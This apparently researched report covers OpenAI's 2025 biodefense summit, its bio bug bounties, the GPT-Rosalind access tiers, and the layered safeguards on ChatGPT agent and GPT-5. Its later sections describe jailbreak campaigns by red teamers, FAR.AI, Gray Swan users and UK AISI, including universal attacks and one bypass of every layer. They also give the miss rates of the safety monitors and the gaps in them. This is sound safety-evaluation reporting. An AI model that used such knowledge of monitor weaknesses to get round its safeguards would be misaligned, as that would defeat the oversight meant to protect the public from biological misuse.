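# OpenAI's July 2025 biodefense summit and GPT-5 bio bug bounty

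## What OpenAI announced in June 2025

In July 2025 OpenAI hosted a biodefence summit for a select group of government researchers and non-governmental organisations. That summer it also opened two "bio bug bounties", first for ChatGPT agent and then for GPT-5, which offered vetted researchers money for finding a single prompt that defeated the model's biological safeguards.

OpenAI announced the summit in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, a blog post of 18 June 2025. The company forecast that its coming models would be able to help people with little training make biological weapons, and described what it had already done about this and what it still planned to do. The contests tested safeguards of the kind described in the post.

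### The Preparedness Framework and the High threshold

Much biological knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves both legitimate research and weapons work. A scientist developing a vaccine and a person trying to grow a pathogen may need to fix the same failed experiment, so a model that refused to discuss virology at all would also hinder the scientist. OpenAI tries to measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains from a model compared with other available resources. A model that only repeats a textbook gives very little uplift, even if the subject is alarming.

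The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI first published it in December 2023. The version in force in June 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from 15 April that year and covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. It addresses risks of "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

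A model has High capability in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help, beyond what unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 would give, that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. A "novice" is anyone with a basic technical background in the field. A model reaches the next level, Critical, if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering cycle for a regulated or novel threat without human intervention.

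The definition of High leaves much to judgement. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that it is unclear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. OpenAI gives no number that would settle this. It runs automated tests with warning levels set in advance, but bases its final finding on "holistic judgment".

That judgement starts with the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI. The group reads the test results, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, then makes the decision. Leadership also appoints the group's members and can decide without them. The board's Safety and Security Committee provides oversight and can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Outside experts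 may advise, but nobody outside the company has a vote.

Once a model reaches High, OpenAI must secure it against theft during development and have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before releasing it. OpenAI can argue that the safeguards are sufficient because users cannot get dangerous help from the model, because monitors will catch those who do before the harm grows too large, or because only trustworthy people have access.

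The first of these grounds depends on resistance to jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give answers its safeguards should prevent. A single universal jailbreak works across many harmful questions. It is the more serious failure because anyone planning a weapon would have a long series of questions to ask. Developers look for such weaknesses by red teaming, in which people attack a system as an adversary would. OpenAI also listed the results of public jailbreak bounties among the evidence it might use, so its policy included the idea of a contest three months before the first one opened.

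OpenAI can loosen the requirement if it confirms that another developer has released a model of High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the policy the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

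### What was in place and what was promised

OpenAI had first made this forecast in February, in its *Deep Research System Card* (2025). A system card is the safety report OpenAI publishes with a model. It repeated the warning in April in its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), writing that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The Safety Advisory Group placed both models below High.

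The results behind that finding were mixed. The models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. Every model tested beat the average human score of 40% on 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. But on 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, none reached 54%, which OpenAI treated as the consensus score of 19 scientists with doctorates.

In June, OpenAI described preparations for models it had not yet released, and its commitments were at different stages. It had already put initial versions of the safeguards on o3 and other models below the threshold, partly to learn from running them, and the board's committee had reviewed the approach.

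| Commitment | What OpenAI described | Status on 18 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Models refuse requests that are explicitly harmful or enable weapons work | In place, to continue |
| Dual-use questions | The public gets high-level answers, without step-by-step instructions or detailed laboratory troubleshooting | Principles in place; OpenAI put the cautious default in the future tense |
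| Always-on detection | Monitors block suspicious answers and trigger automated review, with human review when needed | In place across products with frontier models |
| Account enforcement | Suspensions, further investigation and, in egregious cases, possible notice to law enforcement | In place |
| Expert red teaming | Outside teams try to get past all the defences together | Under way |
| Security of model weights | Access limits, monitoring, controls on data leaving the network, an insider-risk programme | In place |
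| Biodefense summit | A meeting with government researchers and non-governmental organisations | Promised for July |
| Access for vetted institutions | "Maximally helpful" models for legitimate biological work | Rules in development, no date |
| DNA synthesis screening | Stronger screening of synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids | Recommended as joint public and private work; no measure of OpenAI's own named |
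| Biosecurity startups | Active support for new companies in the field | Promised, with no sum or date |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run the model without OpenAI's monitors. Red teaming in biology is hard to staff because most people skilled at attacking models cannot judge whether a biological answer is dangerous, and most biologists have no experience attacking models. OpenAI said it was using both groups and pairing them for the most sophisticated tests.

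OpenAI's cautious default combined restrictions on the public with trusted access for vetted institutions. A laboratory that works on countermeasures may need the same troubleshooting help that OpenAI meant to withhold from the public. In June, OpenAI was much further along in restricting that help than in exempting vetted institutions.

OpenAI wanted to use the summit to discuss dual-use risks, share progress, explore how its models could speed up biodefense research, and deepen its partnerships with the US and aligned governments. The summit was the only one of the forward-looking promises with a date. The items on DNA synthesis and startups were closer to statements of support, and it would be hard to say what would count as breaking them.

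### Acting before proof of harm

OpenAI wrote that would-be attackers still faced barriers, because they needed access to laboratories and sensitive materials, but that "those barriers are not absolute". It did not think it acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how strong the safeguards should be.

In the same post, OpenAI admitted that its capability assessments depend on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would get to a weapon, and that they cannot definitively predict real-world misuse. This uncertainty is a reason to prepare safeguards early. If a test could reliably show that a model was harmless, there would be little risk in waiting for the result. But nobody can run the decisive experiment, which would mean asking novices to make a weapon. The nearest substitute is a wet-lab uplift study, in which novices attempt a harmless stand-in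 task in a real laboratory. OpenAI said it was investing in such studies and would prepare its safeguards without waiting for them.

Under this reasoning, a High classification proves fairly little about what a novice could do. Ho and Berg (2025) had made much the same point five days before the post, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* Writing for the research group Epoch AI, they reviewed eight developers' biological tests after OpenAI's rival Anthropic added protections to its Claude Opus 4 model in May. About half of OpenAI's tests were automatically graded question sets. Models had come close to perfect scores on most of the published sets, so a high score was no longer very informative. For most of the other tests, developers disclosed so little that outsiders had to take the results on trust.

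Ho and Berg also considered two objections from sceptics, that weapons work needs hands-on skill that nobody can learn from text, and that it needs expensive laboratories that are hard to acquire unnoticed. They thought existing tests did not fully answer either objection. But they considered neither decisive, because virologists do not seem to rank hands-on skill far above the other obstacles, and quite a lot of people already have access to suitable facilities. Even a wet-lab study could overstate the danger by supplying a ready-made laboratory, or understate it by running for too short a time with participants who lack an attacker's motivation.

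They concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to build bioweapons, but that Anthropic was still largely justified in taking precautions because the tests could not rule out the danger. They were not writing about OpenAI's announcement, but nearly the same argument applies to it.

### Reactions that week

The most widely repeated remark came from Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* that he expected "some of the successors" of o3 to reach High. He said the worry was copying threats that experts already know well, not inventing new ones. He also said that neither 99% nor "one in 100,000 performance" would be accurate enough for detection: "We basically need, like, near perfection." Human reviewers would have to find whatever the automated systems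 missed, quickly enough to prevent harm.

OpenAI's published figure fell short of that standard. In a simulation before the release of o3, the company's biological monitor missed 4 of 309 conversations that red teamers had flagged as unsafe, a catch rate of 98.7%. The conversations were deliberately hard cases, so the rate does not describe ordinary use. But OpenAI did not simulate attackers who change their approach after a block, who are the people Heidecke's standard is about.

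Some coverage overstated the warning. Nolan's Fortune article, *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding bioweapons development* (2025), reported that OpenAI expected some models to reach its "highest risk tier", although the expected tier was High, which is below Critical. The article also said that people with no scientific background might be able to make dangerous agents. Futurism accused the company of "bragging" that its models might build brand-new bioweapons, then quoted Heidecke saying that this was not the concern. BGR (2025), by contrast, thought the news was "not as bad as it sounds" because OpenAI had given the warning to explain its precautions.

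ZME Science doubted the precautions themselves, calling the plan to give only general answers on dual-use subjects a fragile defence. It objected that nobody had tested such a combination of safeguards in the real world at the scale now approaching. In *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons*, Jackson (2025) found it notable that the post came a day after OpenAI accepted a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense, but she offered no evidence of a connection.

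Futurism's complaint that OpenAI was going ahead with models it considered dangerous, instead of stopping short of them, was stronger than its complaint about bragging. The Preparedness Framework does not resolve the first complaint. At the High threshold, OpenAI must withhold a release until the safeguards are good enough, but it may continue development. It must halt development only at the Critical threshold, until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet the Critical standard.

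### Timeline, June to September 2025

- **18 June:** OpenAI publishes its post on biology and announces the summit.
- **July:** The biodefense summit takes place.
- **17 July:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. According to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, it is the first launch that the company treats as High in biology. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) the company calls this a precaution and says it lacks "definitive evidence" that the model meets the threshold. Applications open the same day for the first contest, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), with testing from 29 July.
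- **7 August:** OpenAI releases GPT-5. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) it treats the reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking, as High in biology.
- **25 August:** Applications open for the second contest, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025). The deadline is at first 8 September, as reported in LatestLY's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Programme* (2025), and later 15 September.
- **16 September:** Testing begins in the GPT-5 contest.

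## The July 2025 biodefense summit and what followed

Very little is on record about the summit beyond OpenAI's description beforehand and one sentence in an outside account. Far more is on record about the policies OpenAI had announced alongside it, especially the plan to give vetted institutions less restricted models. By October 2026, that plan had grown into a family of models with several ways to apply for access.

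### What is on record

Nikki Teran is a senior technical consultant at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, a post mainly about the release of ChatGPT agent, she wrote that the summit brought government researchers and non-governmental organisations together to explore biodefense uses of OpenAI's models, and that it "incorporated some exploration of opportunities to reduce dual-use risks".

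In June, OpenAI had listed dual-use risks first among the meeting's topics, but Teran's wording makes them sound like a smaller part of it. Her account is weak evidence of how the guests spent their time, since she did not say whether she had attended. OpenAI's own plans also leaned towards applications, as it wanted to learn how AI could support biodefense work "from countermeasures to novel therapies".

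No exact date, venue, guest list, agenda or report has turned up for the summit, although any of these may exist. Without them, readers cannot judge whether OpenAI invited people who doubted its plans, what it showed its guests, or whether it changed anything in response. The date alone would show whether the guests met before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July, and so could in principle have influenced its safeguards, or were discussing a product already in use.

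It is also hard to credit the summit with what came later. OpenAI's June post had already included trusted access, DNA synthesis screening and support for startups before the summit took place. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI's May 2026 announcement, recounts the company's earlier biosecurity work and names ChatGPT agent and several outside partners, but not the summit. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) does not mention the summit either, although it is a plan for much the same agenda. The summit may still have shaped these steps, but no source found so far makes the connection.

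### Trusted access and GPT-Rosalind

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced a Life Science Research Special Access Program for vetted researchers. It went further on 16 April 2026, when it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery. The model was at first open only to qualified enterprise customers in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). The drug companies Amgen and Moderna were among the early users.

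OpenAI explained the safeguards most fully when it updated the model in June. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI trained this version not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, but still to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully enable biological weapons. A scientist can therefore get detailed laboratory help that OpenAI withholds from the public, and the main protection is the vetting of customers. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI can justify releasing a model by limiting who can use it.

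OpenAI's *Request access* form for the research preview required applicants to show that their organisation was doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit. The organisation also needed procedures for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person responsible for safety. It could give access only to people with an approved need, and had to be able to withdraw that access promptly. The person submitting the form had to pass a government ID check, and applicants outside government also had to go through business verification and compliance screening.

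OpenAI monitors approved customers differently from the public. It looks for misuse of GPT-Rosalind-5.5 through automated classifiers, warning signs in the activity of an account or organisation, information from customers and, in some cases, specialist review. It can then ask questions, restrict the customer or revoke access. It does not run automated monitors that block the model's answers in real time. This is easier on legitimate users, whose work may look alarming to a filter, but OpenAI may notice a dangerous answer only after the user has read it. OpenAI gives no figures for how often or how quickly this monitoring catches misuse.

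The specialised model outperforms OpenAI's other models on only some biology tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% on a test built from real laboratory protocols, against 55.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5, but it did worse than GPT-5.5 on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI had not specifically trained it on virology or on creating biological threats, and on tests of these subjects it trailed GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses about ten times as much computing power to answer. OpenAI treated both GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as High in biology and below Critical. The added risk therefore seems to come more from the looser refusals and the missing real-time block than from greater ability.

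### Who can get access now

OpenAI widened access to GPT-Rosalind in stages. It offered the June update in preview to eligible organisations worldwide (Tarre, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). On 11 September it ended the preview and opened the model globally to organisations that pass its review. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for eligible laboratories on 15 October. The newest version came at the end of that month, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) is dated 30 October.

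OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of institutional access, Discovery and Research. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments, and OpenAI monitors it more strictly. Research is for what the company calls frontier biological work and requires a further review. Only a limited set of Research organisations can use the newest model. The split lets OpenAI admit more institutions without giving all of them its strongest biology model.

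| Route | Who can apply | What they get | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Organisations with an enterprise or business agreement | The 5.5 model, with stricter monitoring | Approval by OpenAI; internal use only |
| Research | The same organisations, after further review | A 5.5 research model and, for a limited set, GPT-6 Rosalind Research | Separate approval; internal use only |
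| Academic Plan | Laboratories at US universities | Complimentary seats, without access through OpenAI's programming interface (API) | The head of the laboratory or a designated lead applies |
| Rosalind Biodefense, for developers | Academic, non-profit and government-affiliated teams, and small to midsized companies, worldwide | Free use through the API | A defensive project with clear public benefit and a plan for sharing results |
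| Government access | Selected US government and allied bodies | GPT-Rosalind for approved health and biodefense work | Defined projects, authorised users and expert review of results |

Approval for one university laboratory does not cover another, even if both use the university's email addresses. An organisation with access through ChatGPT needs separate approval for the API. Approved customers may not give outsiders access to the model through their own products or services.

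### Rosalind Biodefense and the government partners

On 29 May 2026 OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense for developers and extended access to government partners. It reasoned that restricting the public was not enough, and that people working to prevent or detect outbreaks should have stronger tools than everyone else. The developer programme covers work such as modelling how a disease spreads, detecting outbreaks early, slowing transmission without medicine, and developing vaccines, drugs and other medical countermeasures.

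OpenAI's application page, *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, requires applicants to explain the problem, why AI would help, what success would look like and how they would work responsibly. OpenAI prefers projects with a clear plan for sharing their results widely. This preference makes sense for a better outbreak model but is more awkward for dual-use work, where a published method might also help an attacker. The application has separate sections on biosecurity and access controls.

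It is also somewhat unclear how finished tools would reach their users. OpenAI wants developers to create "products and interventions", but its general rules allow GPT-Rosalind's API only for internal research tools and applications. A team building a warning service for outside hospitals would presumably need different terms, which OpenAI does not set out on the application page.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, is examining how OpenAI's tools could help its scientists choose promising countermeasures and connect computer simulations with experiments. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intends to use GPT-Rosalind to speed up the screening of altered enzymes, partly for new treatments and partly to study emerging threats. OpenAI also gave access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which is trying to speed up vaccine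 development, including for the Ebola outbreak under way at the time. These are plans and early collaborations, and OpenAI reported no vaccine, treatment or warning system from them.

OpenAI began working with the government on biology well before the summit, building the kind of partnerships it wanted the summit to deepen. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced in July 2024 that its researchers were working with OpenAI on a study of biological risks from AI. By April 2026, OpenAI was also describing work with Los Alamos on designing proteins and catalysts, so the relationship had expanded beyond measuring risk to include using the models for science. According to R&D World, OpenAI's models were by then in use at the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories.

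### The June 2026 action plan

OpenAI published its action plan on 4 June 2026, six days after launching Rosalind Biodefense. The plan has five parts:

- **Trusted access:** giving advanced models to government teams, laboratories, companies and non-profits that have the expertise and controls to use them.
- **Medical countermeasures:** helping researchers move faster from a scientific question to a tested treatment or vaccine.
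- **Early warning:** combining clinical, genetic, agricultural and environmental data to spot outbreaks sooner.
- **Diagnostics and response:** supporting test development, emergency planning and protective measures such as cleaner air and better respirators.
- **Measurement:** testing how much the models help defenders, as well as how much they could help an attacker.

OpenAI says it will favour partners with a clearly defensive or public-benefit mission, and projects small enough to evaluate. Experts must review the work and check it against real results. The plan excludes any help with what a US executive order defines as dangerous gain-of-function research (broadly, experiments that make a pathogen more harmful).

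The last of the five commitments may be the most useful, because a biology model can do well on tests without making anyone better prepared. OpenAI accepts this and wants evaluations that distinguish "promising demonstrations from validated progress". It suggests trying the tools in preparedness exercises to see whether readiness improves. But the plan has no budget, deadlines or numerical targets, even for the outcomes by which OpenAI asks others to judge its work, such as earlier warning and faster response.

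Much of the plan also depends on governments, which OpenAI asks to fund testing, support manufacturing and modernise their purchasing rules. All three requests make sense for public health, since a promising vaccine candidate is of little use if nobody can test or produce it. Easier purchasing would also help OpenAI sell to governments, so its commercial interest and its biodefense argument both support that change.

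### DNA synthesis screening and Valthos

Researchers routinely order custom synthetic DNA from companies. In synthesis screening, the supplier checks whether an order matches a dangerous sequence and whether the customer has a legitimate reason for it. Screening can stop an order regardless of which AI model the customer used. This matters because other developers may not take the same precautions as OpenAI, as the company noted in June 2025.

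In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking the US Congress to act on synthesis screening, according to FoxxeLabs' *AI Giants Unite on Biosecurity*. They warned that the expertise needed to work with synthetic DNA and RNA had limited their misuse, and that AI was weakening this barrier. By FoxxeLabs' account, the letter appeared at about the same time as Rosalind Biodefense. OpenAI mentioned synthesis screening only in passing in its own action plan, as part of a broader defence.

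OpenAI also invested in Valthos, a biosecurity startup, which is a more concrete step than its earlier general promise of support.

### The case for arming defenders, and the worry about access

OpenAI argues for wider access because it expects biological capabilities to spread whatever it does. If so, refusing everyone would leave vaccine researchers and public-health teams without help, while an attacker might eventually find another model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI therefore wants to build defences "before less responsible actors can use similar capabilities for harm".

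The argument is strong for tasks where better analysis leads quickly to action, such as spotting an unusual cluster of infections, but weaker where something other than analysis causes the delay. OpenAI itself points out that progress in biology depends on laboratories, materials, manufacturing and clinical systems, which a better model cannot supply. Attackers need laboratories and materials too, but they do not need to prove that a product is safe or make enough of it for a whole population. Earlier access might therefore help defenders less than it first appears.

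The opposing worry is that the same help could reach someone who would misuse it. A writer in the Miami Herald argued that a model able to reason about molecules, proteins and genes could speed up a cure but also "lower the bar for a catastrophe". In her post on ChatGPT agent, Teran broadly praised OpenAI's precautions but asked how it would vet researchers for trusted access without weakening security, and how quickly it could detect and stop someone trying to exploit the system.

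OpenAI has since answered the question about vetting in some detail, but its answer on detection is much less complete. Detection matters more as access widens, because every approved organisation brings more users and more accounts that someone could steal. Checking an institution's identity and purpose reveals little about one employee's intentions, so OpenAI relies partly on the customer, which must decide who has a legitimate need for the model and run its own controls against insiders.

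## The biological safeguards and how they tested

OpenAI later vetted GPT-Rosalind's customers, but it did not vet users of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 that way, so most of the protection had to come from the system itself. The company layered several safeguards so that dangerous help would reach a user only if all of them failed, and it expected to find and ban people who kept trying to get such help.

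### How the system handles a question

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse every request for help with weapons and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. A user who asks a typical dual-use question, such as why a virus keeps failing to grow in the laboratory, should get some general biology but no diagnosis of the failed experiment.

OpenAI also trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer that is still safe, whatever the user's intent appears to be. It calls this method safe completions. Older models had learned to either answer or refuse a request based on the user's apparent intent. That works badly in biology, where intent is often unclear and much of the danger comes from the details of an answer.

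Two other AI models check the conversation in case this training fails. A fast topic classifier decides only whether the content concerns biology. If it does, the content goes to the generation monitor, a reasoning model that sorts the answer into one of three categories:

- **Biological weaponization:** help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as getting around the screening of DNA orders.
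- **High-risk dual-use biology:** help that would meaningfully enable someone to design, modify, grow or deploy a self-replicating biological agent, even if the purpose is a vaccine.
- **Low-risk dual-use biology:** general explanations that would not directly equip anyone for laboratory work.

Teran compared the categories to red, yellow and green traffic lights. The monitor should stop answers in the two more dangerous categories and let general explanations through. The checks cover all traffic and run on the user's messages, the model's use of outside tools and the final answer. OpenAI acknowledged that in ChatGPT agent, forbidden material could appear briefly in the visible summary of the agent's work, even if the monitor then blocked the final answer.

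The last safeguard is account review. Automated systems and human reviewers, including specialists in biological threats, look for users trying to create a weapon. They can ban those users and watch for them returning under other accounts. OpenAI tested this on two days of red-team traffic, and its staff banned every active tester. The test was fairly easy, since red teamers ask many alarming questions in a short time and a patient attacker might not.

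OpenAI relies on bans because it expects that an attacker would need a model's help repeatedly over weeks or months, which would give reviewers time to act. It came to this conclusion after working with outside biosecurity experts to map the steps someone would take to turn a known respiratory virus into a weapon.

### What changed when GPT-5 went into the API

GPT-5 was the first model that OpenAI both treated as High in biology and offered to developers through its API. This made account review harder because OpenAI can see which developer sent a request, but not necessarily which of the developer's customers wrote it. Banning a whole company for one customer's behaviour would also affect its other customers.

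OpenAI therefore added a safety_identifier field that developers can use to distinguish their users. If a user looks suspicious, OpenAI can hold back the model's answers until the monitor has checked them, or reject that user's requests. The field was optional at first, but OpenAI said it would recommend the field to developers whose traffic repeatedly sought harmful biological information, and might cut off those who declined to use it. OpenAI also screens model output for customers whose contracts forbid it to store their data.

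### Why OpenAI treated both models as High

OpenAI had no definitive evidence that either model met the High threshold, but it treated both as if they did, for different reasons. Its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and with ChatGPT agent it worried that several seemingly minor improvements could together push a model over it.

There was also some evidence of new ability. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models, chose ten questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5. Seven experts then spent three to five hours each with a version of the agent without refusal training. They thought it could compress days of research into minutes, especially for graduate students with laboratory experience. But they found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by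 months.

The case for labeling GPT-5 High was weaker, because SecureBio found gpt-5-thinking about as capable in biology as o3, which OpenAI had placed below High four months earlier. OpenAI said it was applying the label mainly for "organizational readiness", because later updates might be more capable.

### How each layer did on its own

OpenAI tested the models' training separately from the monitors, using prompts from red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety who had tried to get forbidden help from ChatGPT agent. The older o3 responded safely to 82.9% of these prompts, ChatGPT agent to 87.9%, and gpt-5-thinking to 92.1%. The share of unsafe answers from gpt-5-thinking was less than half that of o3. On a gentler set of prompts that resembled risky questions from real users, o3 scored 89.9% and gpt-5-thinking 95.7%.

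This is a clear improvement, but the prompts were a fixed set from an earlier campaign, and people attacking GPT-5 directly might have found more effective ones. Even on this set, gpt-5-thinking gave an unsafe answer to roughly one prompt in thirteen, leaving those answers for the monitors to catch.

OpenAI described the classifier and the monitor by their recall and precision. Recall is the share of relevant content that a filter catches, and precision is the share of what it catches that is relevant.

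| Filter | What it should catch | Test cases | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Anything about biology | A sample representing ordinary traffic | 0.960 | 0.737 |
| Generation monitor | Weaponization and high-risk dual-use content | Deliberately hard cases, labelled by biology experts | 0.838 | 0.647 |

The classifier missed 4% of the biology content, and about a quarter of what it flagged was not biology. Those false alarms do little harm, because the monitor then checks the flagged content. The monitor's errors matter more. It missed about 16% of the dangerous cases, and about 35% of its flags fell on acceptable content, which in practice would mean blocking legitimate answers. OpenAI chose this balance deliberately, preferring to inconvenience some scientists rather than let more dangerous answers through. The monitor probably does better in everyday use,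 since the test included borderline cases and jailbreaks that had worked against an earlier version. OpenAI used the same two filters for GPT-5 without retesting them.

OpenAI did not publish a combined catch rate for the two filters in either system card. Multiplying their recalls gives about 80%, but the real rate for dangerous content could be well above or below that. The classifier's recall of 0.960 applies to biology in general, most of it harmless. The classifier might catch almost every openly dangerous question but miss disguised ones quite often, and a disguise that fools it may also help against the monitor. The calculation also requires the monitor's recall on the dangerous content that the classifier passes on, but OpenAI measured the monitor on a hand-picked set. The overall catch rate could be higher because the system checks each exchange at several points and the model may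 refuse before either filter has to act.

### Attacks before release

A fixed test also cannot show what happens when attackers learn from their failures. Before each release, OpenAI had testers try to defeat the safeguards. The testers included biologists, the AI safety research group FAR.AI, users of the security company Gray Swan's red-teaming platform, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

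| Model | Attackers | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 16 experienced red teamers with relevant doctorates | 179 submissions | 16 above OpenAI's risk threshold |
| ChatGPT agent | FAR.AI | 40 hours over two weeks | Three flaws that defeated some layers but not all |
| ChatGPT agent | UK AISI | Four rounds of attacks and fixes | Seven universal attacks, all patched |
| GPT-5 | 19 red teamers with biology doctorates, using the API | About 380 hours over ten days | 46 reports of possible jailbreaks, 3 with practically useful content |
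| GPT-5 | Users of Gray Swan's platform | 28,367 attempts | 277 successful jailbreak reports (0.98%) |
| GPT-5 | FAR.AI | 80 hours over one week | Several partial flaws, and one possible full bypass that badly degraded the answers |
| GPT-5 | UK AISI | Continuing work since May | Several jailbreaks of the model, one of which evaded every layer |

The 179 submissions for ChatGPT agent do not give a success rate. The testers considered 110 of them unsafe and wanted a second opinion on the other 69, including 25 where the model seemed too cautious. For each of the 16 serious submissions, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content, but it did not say how many it fixed.

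In the GPT-5 tests, the attackers mostly got past the model's training, leaving the monitor as the main defence. OpenAI said the monitor would have blocked all three useful results from the biologists. OpenAI also reviewed 60 examples from Gray Swan's users, ten for each of six types of jailbreak. The monitor would have blocked 58, and OpenAI attributed the other two to errors in its grading. These are good results, but they come from checking finished attacks, and an attacker who saw an answer blocked could change the attack and try again.

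At Gray Swan's success rate of about one in a hundred, someone with time to make hundreds of attempts could still succeed, unless their account was shut down first. In a parallel test on the same platform, the system blocked attackers once every four messages on average, which would give reviewers plenty of warning.

FAR.AI had already warned when it tested ChatGPT agent that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. But it considered this monitoring more robust than checking only the final answer, and it found the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models.

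### What the government testers contributed

UK AISI found the most serious weaknesses, but it had far more help than a real attacker would have. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the institute could use prototype safeguards and models with some guardrails removed, and could read OpenAI's internal biology policy and the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI also turned off account bans during the institute's tests. The two teams met roughly once a week from May until GPT-5's release in August.

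UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some of the problems were in the monitors, and OpenAI retrained its classifiers or tested them against the institute's attacks. Others were in how OpenAI had set up the product, which could let harmful content in or out without triggering the checks, and a test of the monitor alone would probably have missed them.

OpenAI was still patching the attack that evaded every layer when it released GPT-5. It argued that developing such an attack would in practice have raised many flags and led to a ban. That is plausible, since UK AISI could keep working where an ordinary user would have been banned. But on release day, OpenAI was therefore relying partly on account review to cover a known weakness in the other layers.

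OpenAI reported that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end of the work, when a full bypass required sophisticated techniques. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested the biological safeguards, but OpenAI published no separate results from those tests. In September, OpenAI credited CAISI with finding two flaws, which concerned attackers taking control of ChatGPT agent's computer sessions, not biology. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

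### The novice study

OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent, with its safeguards on, would help beginners. A contractor recruited people with backgrounds in science or engineering but not biology. Each took two one-hour written quizzes about producing a biological agent, either abrin (a plant toxin) or anthrax. They had search engines and other ordinary resources for one quiz and ChatGPT agent for the other.

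On the abrin quiz, the average score was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On the anthrax quiz, it was 37.8% without the agent and 36.9% with it. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it defined as 0.6 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary between people). OpenAI found no effect of that size.

With 33 to 48 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The published margins of error allow for anything from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 15 on the abrin quiz, and from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of about 11 on anthrax. The study gives reasonable evidence against a large benefit but very little against a modest one. OpenAI later wrote that novices "were unable to gain significant uplift", which a reader could easily take to mean that the agent did not help them.

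The quiz also lasted only an hour, while the attack OpenAI envisions would involve weeks or months of use. OpenAI called the exercise an imperfect proxy that provided "some additional reassurance", which seems about right.

### Outside verdicts

Teran called OpenAI's approach to ChatGPT agent industry-leading, partly because the company had published so much about its testing. But she thought the real test would be how the protections performed over the following months, and asked how well the traffic-light system would resist jailbreaks. OpenAI's September account of UK AISI's work partly answered that question. The system had improved a good deal, but skilled testers with special access had still beaten it.

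Transformer was more worried that the public was depending on companies' self-reporting and goodwill, with minimal regulation, though it gave OpenAI credit for taking precautions. It contrasted OpenAI with xAI, which had released Grok 4 a week earlier without any safety information. The criticism of self-reporting applies to most of the results above, because OpenAI chose what to publish from a longer internal report. Transformer considered UK AISI's involvement a real advance, and knew of no earlier case in which a government body had directly made a model safer.

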